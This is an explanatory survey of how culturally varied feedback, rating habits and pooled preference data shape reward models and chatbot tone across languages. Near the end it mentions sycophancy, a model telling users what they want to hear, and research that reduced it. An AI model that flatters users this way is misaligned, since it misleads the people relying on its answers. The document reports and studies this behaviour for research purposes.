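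If an A/B test assigns users at random, each version gets a similar mix of strict and lenient users, so neither has an unfair advantage. But the mix still affects which improvements the test can detect. When satisfaction rises from 1 to 3, only lenient users switch to thumbs-up. When it rises from 3 to 5, only strict users switch, because lenient users were already pressing thumbs-up. A test with mostly lenient users could therefore miss an improvement from 3 to 5, even if every user noticed it.

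OpenAI's account did not compare countries, so the episode is evidence that rating habits can influence a model, but not that cultural differences in those habits have done so.

Most users don't press either button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied an AI coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it, with a total of about 36,000 turns. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%.

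When feedback is this rare, small differences in how often people give it can matter a lot. Suppose two equally large groups are disappointed by the same number of replies, but one presses thumbs-down after 2% of disappointments and the other after 0.5%. The first group will supply four times as many thumbs-down. Because both groups rarely press the button, the company may not notice that most of the thumbs-down come from one of them. Lambert says he has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up.

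Nam and colleagues propose reading users' next messages instead. A language model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, over 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Its labels matched the researchers' in 75% of sampled turns. But it found seven times as many negative messages as positive ones, and its examples of strong dissatisfaction were blunt ("this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!"). Polite complaints may be labeled neutral, so the method avoids differences in how people use buttons but is still open to error from differences in how they word their reactions.

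The design of feedback buttons can affect who uses them. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback and found that the controls were often hard to find or unclearly worded. They included only products available in English and tested their own improved design on 13 eBay users in the United States. It is not yet known whether people elsewhere would understand these controls the same way.

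### British enthusiasm and Dutch doubts

A recent survey shows how hard it is to separate scale use from attitude. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, asked 4,641 people in seven countries whether they had used AI chatbots for emotional support. The 1,343 who had, between 184 and 200 in each country, then rated their agreement with statements about the chatbots from 1 to 5. The average scores were:

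| | Had used chatbots for support | Benefits | Attitude and use | Trust and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 59% | 4.39 | 4.22 | 4.30 |
| United States | 31% | 4.24 | 4.17 | 4.14 |
| France | 20% | 3.95 | 3.69 | 3.67 |
| Spain | 49% | 3.91 | 3.64 | 3.60 |
| Italy | 29% | 3.89 | 3.53 | 3.63 |
| Germany | 25% | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.65 |
| Netherlands | 21% | 3.75 | 3.42 | 3.49 |

British and American users gave significantly higher ratings than users in every other country on all three measures. The general pattern held when Amat-Lefort and colleagues controlled for age, religion, education, marital status and social position. Country accounted for only about 4% to 6% of the remaining variation, so ratings varied far more within countries than between them.

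The British and Americans may simply like these chatbots more. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that long waits for mental health care might make chatbots more attractive in Britain, and they cite earlier evidence that the Dutch are unusually sceptical of AI. They also suggest that chatbots may work better in English, in which case the ratings would reflect a real difference in quality rather than differences in how people use scales or how open they are to the technology.

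The statements about trust in Amat-Lefort and colleagues' study were favourable, for example that the chatbot is honest about its limitations, so a habit of agreeing would raise the scores just as enthusiasm would. The researchers acknowledge that acquiescence and cultural response styles may partly confound their comparisons.

Extreme responding alone is unlikely to explain the results. British and Dutch scores for benefits differ by 0.64 points, so the British would have to turn "agree" into "strongly agree" in 64% of their answers to produce the gap. In Chen and colleagues' study, Americans chose the ends of the scale only about four percentage points more often than the other students, which would add a few hundredths of a point here. The Canadians in that study did not share the American habit, so there is little reason to assume that English-speaking countries have a common response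 style. A general tendency to agree, or a lower standard for what counts as helpful, could affect many more answers, but the survey measured neither.

The share of people who have used the chatbots may be no better a guide to attitudes than ratings are, even though it doesn't depend on a rating scale. British participants were the most likely to have used them and gave the highest ratings, but more Spaniards than Americans had used them and the Spaniards gave much lower ratings. The British figure is hard to compare because 45% of the British participants were aged 25 to 34, compared with 14% of the whole sample, and younger adults used chatbots for support more. People in different countries may also disagree about what counts as emotional support.

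Comparing one person's answers with each other is safer. Across the whole survey, users rated a chatbot's constant availability (4.26) above its low cost (4.12), and someone who rates generously or severely should do so on both questions. Researchers could also avoid the scale by asking people to choose between a chatbot and another source of support. If they need ratings, they could use anchoring vignettes, in which everyone also rates the same fictional cases, to learn how each person uses the scale.

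## What happens when feedback from several communities is pooled

Asking people to choose between two replies cancels out differences in how they use a rating scale. But a company usually combines many people's choices to train one reward model, and those people may disagree about how a good reply should sound. The reward model gives each reply a single score, so training has to settle the disagreement, which it does through a voting rule implicit in the usual formula.

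### One score for everybody

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If replies a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the Bradley-Terry probability that a person chooses a is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

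Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, it minimises the loss

Loss = average of −ln P(chosen reply over rejected reply)

across all the comparisons. If 70% of people choose a blunt correction over a softened one, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model also predicts 70%. This corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A gap of 3 would raise the loss to 0.95, because the model would be very confident and 30% of the choices would contradict it.

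The formula treats those 30% of choices as noise, as if everyone slightly preferred the blunt correction and sometimes picked the other one. It cannot represent two groups that consistently make opposite choices.

### A vote that nobody called

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what happens when feedback is pooled from groups with different preferences. They write the benefit of reply a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, such as the annotator's community. Each person chooses the reply that benefits them more, but the reward model is trained only on p(a, b), the share of people who choose a over b, without access to z.

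They prove that the reward model then ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other replies:

B(a) = average of p(a, b) over all replies b

When the loss is at its lowest, the model's predicted average win rate for each reply equals the actual one, because otherwise a small change in that reply's score would reduce the loss. A higher score raises a reply's predicted chance of beating every other reply, so the replies with higher scores are the ones that win more often on average.

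The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair of replies equally often. It also requires unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out. Real training only approximates these conditions.

Ranking by Borda count can give a very different result from ranking by average benefit. In this invented example, most people like blunt corrections a little better, while a minority strongly dislike them:

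| | Blunt correction | Softened correction |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to 70% of people | 1 | 0.8 |
| Benefit to 30% of people | 0 | 1 |
| Average benefit | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Share who choose it | 70% | 30% |

The softened correction has the higher average benefit, but the reward model gives the blunt one the higher score. A comparison records which reply a person prefers, but not by how much. If the minority valued the blunt correction at 0.9 instead of 0, everyone would still make the same choices, but the blunt correction would have the higher average benefit (0.97 against 0.86). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

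Borda count and average benefit rank replies the same way when people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every reply. Distraction might cause departures like these, but a community's taste for softened criticism does not, because it lowers the value of blunt replies and raises the value of gentle ones. Average benefit isn't always the better guide, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

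The example also assumes that people always choose the reply that benefits them more, however small the difference. Suppose instead that each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their benefits multiplied by 3 as scores. The majority, who care little, choose the blunt correction only 65% of the time, while the minority choose the softened one 95% of the time. The blunt correction then wins 47% of all comparisons, so the reward model ranks the softened one first. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that when people are inconsistent like this, the Borda winner's average benefit is within a limited factor of the best possible, though there is no such limit when people are perfectly consistent.

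### Other replies and stronger training

With only two replies to compare, Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, but with more it can overrule the majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people ranking colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins seven of its ten one-to-one comparisons and blue wins six, so Borda count ranks red first even though three of the five people like blue best.

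Something similar can happen with corrections. If the company adds two vague replies that are worth 0.5 to everybody, the blunt correction wins 70% of the votes against each of its three rivals. The softened correction wins only 30% against the blunt one but 100% against each vague reply, for an average of 77%, so it now gets the highest score. Nobody's preference between the blunt and softened corrections has changed, but what the reward model learns about them depends partly on which other replies the company included.

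Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the result. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. In theory, the best the chatbot can do is to make each reply's new probability proportional to

old probability × exp(r / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot initially gives blunt and softened corrections equally often, a score gap of 0.85 leads it to give blunt ones 70% of the time when β is 1, and 97% of the time when β is 0.25. People who prefer softened corrections made 30% of the choices but would then get the kind they like only 3% of the time. The starting point matters too. A chatbot that began with blunt corrections a fifth of the time would end up at 37% or 88%.

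Siththaranjan and colleagues also examined pooling in real preference data. Annotators had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then used them to score a safe reply and a harmful reply to prompts designed to trick chatbots. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the pooled model. The hidden context was the annotators' instructions, not their community. The experiment shows that pooling conflicting standards affects real reward models, but it is an inference that standards of politeness would combine in the same way.

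### A preference or a habit of reporting

So far, we have assumed that the 30% who chose the softened correction benefited more from it. Suppose instead that everyone values the blunt correction at 1 and the softened one at 0.8, but 30% choose the softened one only because picking the blunt one would feel like endorsing rudeness. The choices still split 70 to 30, but the blunt correction is now better for everyone. A designer who gave the minority softened corrections out of respect for their culture would leave them worse off.

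More comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a general argument for this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. A speaker model is an assumption about the planner. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof needs only a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Even knowing how someone behaves in every situation is therefore not enough to determine what they want.

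Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing, or wants whatever they do. Reversing both what the person wants and how they choose also turns a sensible explanation into one that is about equally simple. For example, someone who chooses softened corrections might want them, or might hate them and always choose what they hate. The argument is not completely formal, because simplicity depends on the language used to write the explanations, and the case that sensible explanations are more complex is mostly qualitative.

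People still manage to work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions may differ from place to place. The paper cites a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Designers from two communities could presumably look at the same 70–30 split and disagree about whether the minority's feedback reflected what they wanted.

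### Data that would help

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two replies reveal the overall balance of opinion but not how much of the disagreement is stable. If 30% of choices favor the softened correction, perhaps 30% of people always choose it, or perhaps everybody chooses it 30% of the time. Asking each person twice would distinguish these possibilities, because the two answers would always match in the first case but only 58% of the time in the second (0.7² + 0.3²).

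It may also be that 40% of people insist on the blunt correction, while the other 60% don't care and split evenly. Letting people abstain would reveal this. Forced choices may hide a lot of agreement that more than one reply is acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators judged the replies to each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts a majority accepted more than one reply.

Neither method separates a preference from a reporting habit, because a person who avoids endorsing rudeness will probably avoid it both times and may not abstain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also recommends repeated ratings, along with clear cases on which every attentive annotator should agree. These checks work well for catching careless answers, but they can miss answers given out of politeness, because those can be consistent.

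To detect a reporting habit, researchers need evidence that the habit is less likely to affect. They could let people choose in private, or tell them they will receive whichever style they choose for the next month. They could also assign blunt and softened corrections at random and record whether people fix their mistakes and come back for more help. If people who had chosen softened corrections did just as well with blunt ones and returned as often, a reporting habit would be the more likely explanation for their choice.

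These tests also depend on assumptions, such as that people return to an assistant they like, but these are more plausible than the assumption that every choice can be taken literally. Recording each annotator's community would show whether communities choose differently, but not why.

### How one community's taste could spread

The cultural group that supplies most of the annotators may make up a minority of users. These annotators' preferences about tone can affect other users only if their comparisons reflect those preferences, the reward model learns them, and training passes them on to the chatbot, including when it speaks other languages. Researchers have studied each step, but mostly with different models and kinds of behaviour.

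Comparisons between replies contain information about tone. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined two popular preference datasets and found that the chosen and rejected replies usually took similar positions on topics such as immigration, and differed mainly in length, tone and writing style. The preferences in such data may not be those of any human community, since GPT-4 judged the replies in one of the two datasets.

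Reward models also respond to style. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model on a prominent benchmark. The study measured how typical each of 4,800 replies was of each of ten language models, by comparing the probability that model assigned to the reply with the probabilities the others assigned. All five reward models tended to score replies higher or lower depending on which language models they resembled. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the style of the AI-written text in their training data. It is an inference that they similarly favour the phrasing of particular human communities.

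Another of their experiments is more relevant to politeness. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy at picking them over plainly stated wrong answers by an average of 22.6%. Many people use the same words to soften a correction they are sure of, so a reward model that penalises the phrase may also penalise courtesy. However, the experiment used factual questions and multiple-choice problems, where a hedge sounds like real doubt.

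The evidence on dialects is more mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gives examples of reward models that reversed their choice of reply when the text changed from mainstream English to African American Language. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in both varieties, with the same correct answer. Eight gave the two versions different scores on average, but the effects were small, and the scores favoured standard English on algorithm problems and African American English on logic and planning. These results suggest that wording affects scores, but not that reward models consistently favour one community. Yang trained no models, so the cause is unknown.

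### From the reward model to the chatbot

A bias in the reward model does not always reach the chatbot. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) had a reward model called Starling score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which one has the best flag. For the countries that also appeared in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking closely matched that of American adults (correlation 0.93). However, the chatbot trained with this reward model did not adopt the ranking. The researchers attribute this to training having little effect on questions that don't come up in it. Tone is part of nearly every conversation, so a bias about tone may pass to the chatbot more easily than opinions about flags, but the researchers did not test this.

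Researchers also compared several chatbots from 2023 with earlier versions of the same models. One task was to guess a secret word from a transcript of one player giving another hints. The earlier versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions, did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian English. The chatbots usually did better with all three, but the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1. One model gained 29 points on American transcripts, 20 on Nigerian and 15 on Indian. The chatbots' answers to survey questions also moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia.

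These results show that training can benefit communities unequally, but pooled comparisons were probably not the main cause. Most of the dialect gap appeared during instruction tuning, when the models imitated example replies, and later preference training changed it much less. Ryan and colleagues studied models that were already trained, so they could not isolate the effect of any one dataset.

Bhatia and colleagues later found the same pattern with newer models and questions about values. Instruction tuning largely determined the models' positions, and preference training on standard data barely changed them. When the researchers built comparisons in which the two replies took opposite sides, direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, did shift the positions. Reinforcement learning with a reward model and a penalty for drifting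 from the starting model still hardly changed them. Since the replies in ordinary comparisons differ mainly in style, training on them may change how a chatbot writes more than the values it expresses, but this too is an inference.

### From English to other languages

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tested how far preference training in one language affects others. They took a model that already handled 23 languages and gave it preference training on 50,000 prompts in English only. GPT-4 Turbo then compared its replies in the other 22 languages with those of the original model. After reinforcement learning, the new model won 46.3% of these comparisons and lost 39.3%, with the rest tied. After direct preference optimisation, it won 42.9% and lost 40.9%. When the same amount of training data covered five languages, the lead from reinforcement learning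 was much larger, at 19.4 percentage points in the 18 languages left out.

The experiment shows that training on English comparisons can change replies in other languages. It provides little evidence about manners, because an AI judge rated the quality of the replies and the translated prompts were chosen to avoid culturally specific references. A reward model had also ranked the training replies, so the preferences did not come directly from any group of annotators.

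Later work has confirmed the transfer and extended it to other behaviour. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning in eleven languages, one at a time, and found that much of the improvement in each language carried over to the others. English was often not the best language to train in. For two of the models, training in Bengali improved performance in Chinese more than training in any other foreign language did. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), models that had learned compassion kept more of it after fine-tuning on English code than after fine-tuning on English helpfulness data, and the difference also appeared in other languages.

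The closest evidence on manners comes from *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used only English data to train a model out of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The model's rate of sycophancy on Chinese prompts fell from 97.5% to 75.2%. Training in one language can therefore change a social habit in another, at least in part. It is not yet known whether directness transfers between languages in the same way. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on English comparisons from a blunt community and another copy on English comparisons from a more indirect one, then asking speakers of other languages to judge the tone of each copy's replies in their languages.

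## What multilingual and multicultural preference data show

A chatbot can learn that some people like softened corrections only if those people helped to make the training data and had softened corrections to choose from. Researchers have recruited thousands of annotators in dozens of countries and found ways to offer them more varied replies. The resulting datasets are informative about the values and local knowledge people want in a reply, but much less so about directness and tone.

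### Who the annotators are

Anthropic's early dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 115 annotators produced the dataset, and 28 of them made most of the comparisons. The published data do not link choices to individual annotators, so researchers cannot check whether people from different backgrounds chose differently.

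Later projects recruited more widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, talk with 21 language models and rate the replies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset made by over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. For *CARE* (2025), Guo, Naous and colleagues had native speakers rate replies to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Community Alignment with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

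| Dataset | Annotators | Size | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early set | 115 | 169,352 comparisons | English |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons | 99% English |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | 40,476 comparisons | 80% English, the rest in 13 other languages |
| CARE | 9, plus 9 who checked a sample | 31,700 replies | Arabic, Chinese, Japanese |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | 34% English, the rest in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi |

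A dataset can have annotators from many countries while most of them are in only a few. For HelpSteer3's general tasks, which make up nearly half of the dataset, 85% of the annotators were in the United States, Britain or Canada. India had 20% of the annotators for programming tasks but under 3% of those for general tasks, so Indian annotators mostly judged code. Annotators for the multilingual tasks were spread more evenly, and the largest national group, in China, made up 13%.

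Kirk and colleagues recruited separately in 33 countries so that the countries with the most active online workers would not dominate PRISM. Their participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all could take part in English. CARE's annotators, by contrast, worked in their own languages, but two people did most of the rating for Chinese culture and two for the whole Arab world.

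### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues examined whether chatbots' usual replies cover the range of what people want. YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the five countries. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast to a groom the user once dated. Each participant saw 20 prompts, mostly in the main language of their country, and chose one of four replies to each.

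Most sets of replies varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity. In each of these sets, two of the four replies leaned in opposite directions, one was balanced, and one was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 according to which way it leaned, then averaged each person's scores.

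In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced position and spread widely around it. The distributions also looked much alike across countries, although Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their prompts were too ordinary to bring out national differences. The World Values Survey covers God and abortion, while their prompts covered topics such as travel and public speaking. For such requests, a user's country would be a poor guide to which values they want in the reply.

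The 21 language models varied much less. Zhang and colleagues gave them the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models gave secular-rational answers that favoured self-expression. This tendency was slightly weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper about Wikipedia, a small Llama model mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi.

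Only 41% of the people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model on each. The other 59% chose replies that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the models' usual English answers.

That figure leaves out every case where someone chose the default Llama reply, which happened 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues had good reason to exclude these choices, because the default reply usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it gave people two ways to choose that side. But Americans still preferred the model's ordinary answer most of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such answers suit only 41% of people.

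The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of an American's 20 prompts would have concerned the two dimensions, and only five or six choices would remain once the default replies were removed, or about three per dimension. Someone who made three random picks among the three other replies would score exactly in the middle only 26% of the time. Some of the spread within countries is therefore due to chance, which also affects the 41%. The spread is unlikely to be all chance, because people in every country still differed considerably when the researchers put the default choices back.

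### When the replies are all alike

People can show a preference only if the replies they compare differ on it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who says "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that mentions their faith, while others would want a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, religious annotators will choose whichever is kindest or clearest, and the reward model will learn about kindness and clarity. Adding more annotators, however diverse, would not help because they would still have no religious reply to choose.

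Developers usually produce the alternatives by sampling, or having a model answer the same prompt several times with some randomness in its choice of words. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies, only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Someone who always wanted a traditional reply therefore couldn't show that preference in 85% of the sets. More randomness did not reliably help, since a model can reword an answer without changing the values in it.

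Just sampling more replies is an inefficient way to include a traditional one. If each reply independently has a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four will include at least one traditional reply about 15% of the time. Raising that to 60% would take 23 replies, which is more than annotators would want to read.

Negatively correlated sampling avoids this by making a reply less likely when the set already contains one of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues did this with a short instruction asking one model for four replies at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither kind.

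They then tested whether the extra variety made preferences easier to learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of replies: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. GPT-4o played an annotator who always favoured one value, such as tradition. The researchers trained models on its choices and had it compare their new replies with those of the untrained versions. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. These are the results for the smaller of two Llama models after direct preference optimisation:

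| Value the annotator favoured | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Replies from 21 different models were little better than replies from one, because the models responded so similarly. Negatively correlated samples from a single model worked much better. They even helped with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured, presumably because the annotator then had a contrasting reply to reject.

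The size of the improvement varied. With other training methods or the larger model, win rates for secular-rational values were only 54% to 64%. In one of the 32 combinations of value, model and method, the original PRISM replies did better than the negatively correlated ones. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, with no human participants. That is a fair way to test whether varied replies make a consistent preference learnable, but human annotators are less consistent.

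Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment. At the start of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated replies and a default Llama reply. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how divided opinion was before a reward model combines their judgments into a single score by something like a Borda count. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, which makes it easier to separate a person's stable preferences from whims.

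### Differences between regions, agreement within cultures

PRISM's data can be compared across regions, although all participants used English. Participants rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the system recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by counting how often people scored one model above another.

Comparing scores from the same person removes most of the effect of response styles, but some remains because small differences in score count as ties. Someone who stays near the middle of the slider will produce more ties and so have less influence on the ranking.

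Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. These shifts may partly reflect chance, because the rankings also changed a lot when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random. Topics mattered too, as one model did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while another did the reverse. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region, so a model's rank in a region may depend partly on what people there asked about.

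Even when people asked the same question, they disagreed about the answers. In one group of near-identical prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People within a country also disagreed substantially. In the representative American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice against three others.

Who picks a model can affect who benefits from it. In one simulation, Kirk and colleagues let random groups of 100 Americans pick a model for everyone. Groups of white participants tended to pick models that the whole sample rated higher than those picked by representative groups, but non-white participants were worse off with the white groups' choices.

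CARE is better suited to measuring agreement within a culture. Guo and colleagues had annotators score replies from nine language models on a scale of 1 to 10 for how well they met native speakers' expectations. A second set of annotators then rated the replies to a sample of the questions. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arab and 0.92 for Japanese culture. Another published measure suggests that two annotators would order roughly 85% to 90% of reply pairs the same way, ignoring ties. This is well above the 63% to 77% agreement reported in studies of general preference data.

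The high agreement is probably due largely to the questions. Many concern local foods, proverbs or customs, and the nine models ranged from very weak to very strong, so annotators often had to tell a right answer from a wrong one. High agreement on this task does not show that Japanese speakers agree almost perfectly about how an assistant should talk to them. The Arab result also depends on a single additional annotator. Each culture's annotators judged only replies to their own set of questions, so CARE does not show how Chinese and Japanese speakers, for example, would differ over the same reply.

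CARE shows that recruiting people who speak a language may not be enough to teach a model about their culture. Guo and colleagues trained four models on about 1,100 Chinese comparisons from HelpSteer3, then tested them on 150 questions about Chinese culture. Three of the four did worse than before training. When the models were trained instead on CARE's Chinese data, which covers about 1,500 questions, all four improved. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.8 out of 10 before training, 3.3 after training on HelpSteer3, and 4.9 after training on CARE. HelpSteer3's prompts are general requests, so the Chinese speakers who judged the replies had few chances to use what they knew about China.

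### What annotators say about tone

Most cultural datasets are about what a model knows or values. Guo and colleagues compare the CARE dataset with 20 others, which typically cover topics such as food, religion, holidays, customs and history. They list communication as a topic for only one of these, CultureBank, which contains no human preference judgements. CARE includes questions about social norms, but a model can explain a norm without following it. For example, it might correctly tell a Japanese user how to refuse an invitation gently, then bluntly refuse that user's next request.

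HelpSteer3 has thousands of judgements in languages other than English, but its instructions gave annotators little freedom to follow their own tastes. Annotators had to decide mainly by helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and they did not rate politeness. They could use length only to break a tie, and were then told to prefer the shorter reply.

Wang and colleagues also filtered out disagreement. Three to five annotators judged each pair of replies, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most. If those three differed by more than two points, the researchers dropped the pair, partly because they thought the task was probably too subjective. This makes the data more consistent, but it would also remove the pairs on which two communities had strongly opposed tastes. The high agreement in the published data, between 0.86 and 0.90, results partly from this filtering.

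In HelpSteer3, annotators in the multilingual part more often called a reply only "slightly better", while those who judged English replies more often called it "better". This difference probably doesn't reflect a habit of restraint outside the English-speaking world, because HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset entirely in English, had the same pattern as the multilingual part. HelpSteer2 and the multilingual part drew on the same collection of older, simpler prompts, which may have produced replies that were closer in quality. Wang and colleagues also point out that a different company managed the multilingual annotators and may have trained them differently.

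Annotators' written explanations are a more promising source. In HelpSteer3, 31% of explanations for general English tasks contained a word about length or detail, compared with 22% in the multilingual part. This is weak evidence that people elsewhere care less about length, because the multilingual explanations were 37% shorter and so mentioned almost everything less often. Wang and colleagues grouped the explanations by type of task instead of by country, and did not count words about tone.

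People comment on an assistant's manner when they have the chance. One PRISM participant complained that the model had not asked any questions, because "a conversation is a back and forth". A Community Alignment annotator praised a reply for its "measured advice". Annotators explained 44% of their choices in Community Alignment, and researchers could use these explanations to compare how often people in the five countries object to bluntness or flattery.

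Researchers can also infer tastes in tone from the replies people choose. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which automatically find recurring features in text, to identify what separates chosen replies from rejected ones. Reddit users favoured informality and jokes, while the annotators for PRISM and Anthropic's early dataset disliked them. These groups are not defined by nationality, and the setting may matter as much as the people, since someone who enjoys jokes on Reddit may not want them from an assistant. Movva and colleagues also predicted choices in Community Alignment better by learning how much each annotator cared about particular subjective features.

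Kirk and colleagues looked for stylistic features that affected PRISM scores. Longer replies scored higher, as did those that ended with a question. Replies scored lower if the model mentioned being an AI without personal opinions, and lower still if it refused to answer. But together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and the analysis pooled participants from every region. The models had instructions to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so the length result applies only to short replies.

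Tone could also partly explain the clearest national difference in Zhang and colleagues' survey. Americans chose the default Llama reply 61% of the time and Indians 35%. It was the only reply written without instructions to express particular values, and it may have sounded more natural to Americans. However, the researchers prepared all the replies in English, and most participants outside the US read translations, which can make a reply sound ruder or stiffer. Careless answers would also pull any country's figure towards 25%, the share expected from random choices among four replies.

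To separate tone from content, annotators would need to compare replies with the same content but different degrees of directness. Negatively correlated sampling could produce such replies if the instruction asked for varied directness instead of diverse values. If every candidate reply softens its criticism, annotators who prefer blunt criticism cannot express that preference, which is the same problem as with the grieving user's four secular replies.

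### Scoring replies in other languages

Data from many communities will help only if the reward model can judge replies in their languages. Zhang and colleagues' survey offers some evidence that a strong AI judge can. They had selected and labelled the survey's replies by hand, and they tested GPT-4o on them in all five languages. Given two replies, it identified the one that leaned more towards self-expression 89% of the time in English and 88% in Hindi, and the one that leaned more towards secular-rational values 80% of the time in both. It did slightly better in French and Italian than in English on both dimensions.

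This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had picked replies that differed clearly and professional translators had preserved the differences. GPT-4o is also a large general-purpose model, whereas many reward models are much smaller. Benchmarks such as M-RewardBench (2025) test in several languages whether a reward model gives the higher score to the reply that the benchmark's makers consider better. This helps find languages that the model handles badly, but a model could pass in Japanese by recognising correct answers and still misjudge how polite they are.

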